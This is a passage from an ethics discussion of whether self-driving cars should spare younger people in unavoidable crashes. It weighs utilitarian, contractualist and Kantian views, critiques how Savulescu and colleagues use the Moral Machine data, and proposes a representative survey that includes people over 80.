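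Savulescu and colleagues apply their method to this preference and two others. The table summarizes what they take each theory to imply.

| Theory | Spare more lives | Spare the younger | Spare women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (produce the most well-being) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contractualism (choose without knowing who you will be) | Yes | Probably, if the age gap is large | No |
| Kantian equality (never trade one person off against another) | No | No | No |

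Utilitarians favor the young because they have more life ahead of them. For contractualism, Savulescu and colleagues draw on a study in which people chose between two infants with different life expectancies, without knowing which patient they would be. Participants mostly saved the one who would live much longer, but they tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference was small, such as 40 years against 41. This suggests a rule that favors a child of 10 over a person of 80 but treats people of 10 and 20 alike. *Collective reflective equilibrium, algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics* describes Harris's "fair innings" argument, which leads to a similar rule by holding that everyone should have the chance to reach a certain age, originally about 70.

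The Moral Machine's headline figure measures a preference for sparing the younger person, so a legislature cannot infer from it that the public supports a rule limited to favoring a child over someone very old.

Savulescu and colleagues also don't screen the data strictly enough. They accept the paper's estimates of differences between demographic groups, although those estimates are almost certainly far too low. They treat the matching results from pictures and written descriptions as a sign that framing had little effect, but visitors had to choose between two deaths in both formats. For age, that restriction seems to matter more than the difference between pictures and text.

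Jaques objects to any rule that tells cars to spare the young over the old. She imagines a supermarket parking lot in which children run about safely while cars swerve into the elderly, who soon stop going out. If cars rarely face such a choice, this exaggerates the danger, because an 80-year-old's risk would hardly change. But her point about policy still holds, because the rule would always shift risk to the same people, who might reasonably feel that the state values them less even if few of them died because of it.

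Age differs from sex or ethnicity when judging the rule's legitimacy. People who live a full life under the rule benefit from it as children and are disadvantaged by it in old age, so each of them could accept it as a fair exchange. But people who are 80 when the rule takes effect would be disadvantaged without ever having benefited. Paulo and colleagues warn against relying on a majority that decides against an identifiable minority, and Moral Machine visitors in their twenties and thirties were voting on a risk that would fall mainly on others.

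When theories conflict, as they do here, collective reflective equilibrium gives public opinion more weight. Yet the majority view on age depends on which options researchers offer. The legislature could survey a representative sample that includes enough people over 80 to report their views separately. Respondents could compare three rules: favor the younger person, favor a child only over someone very old, or ignore age and stay on course. They could then say which of these rules they would accept if the majority disagreed with their choice.
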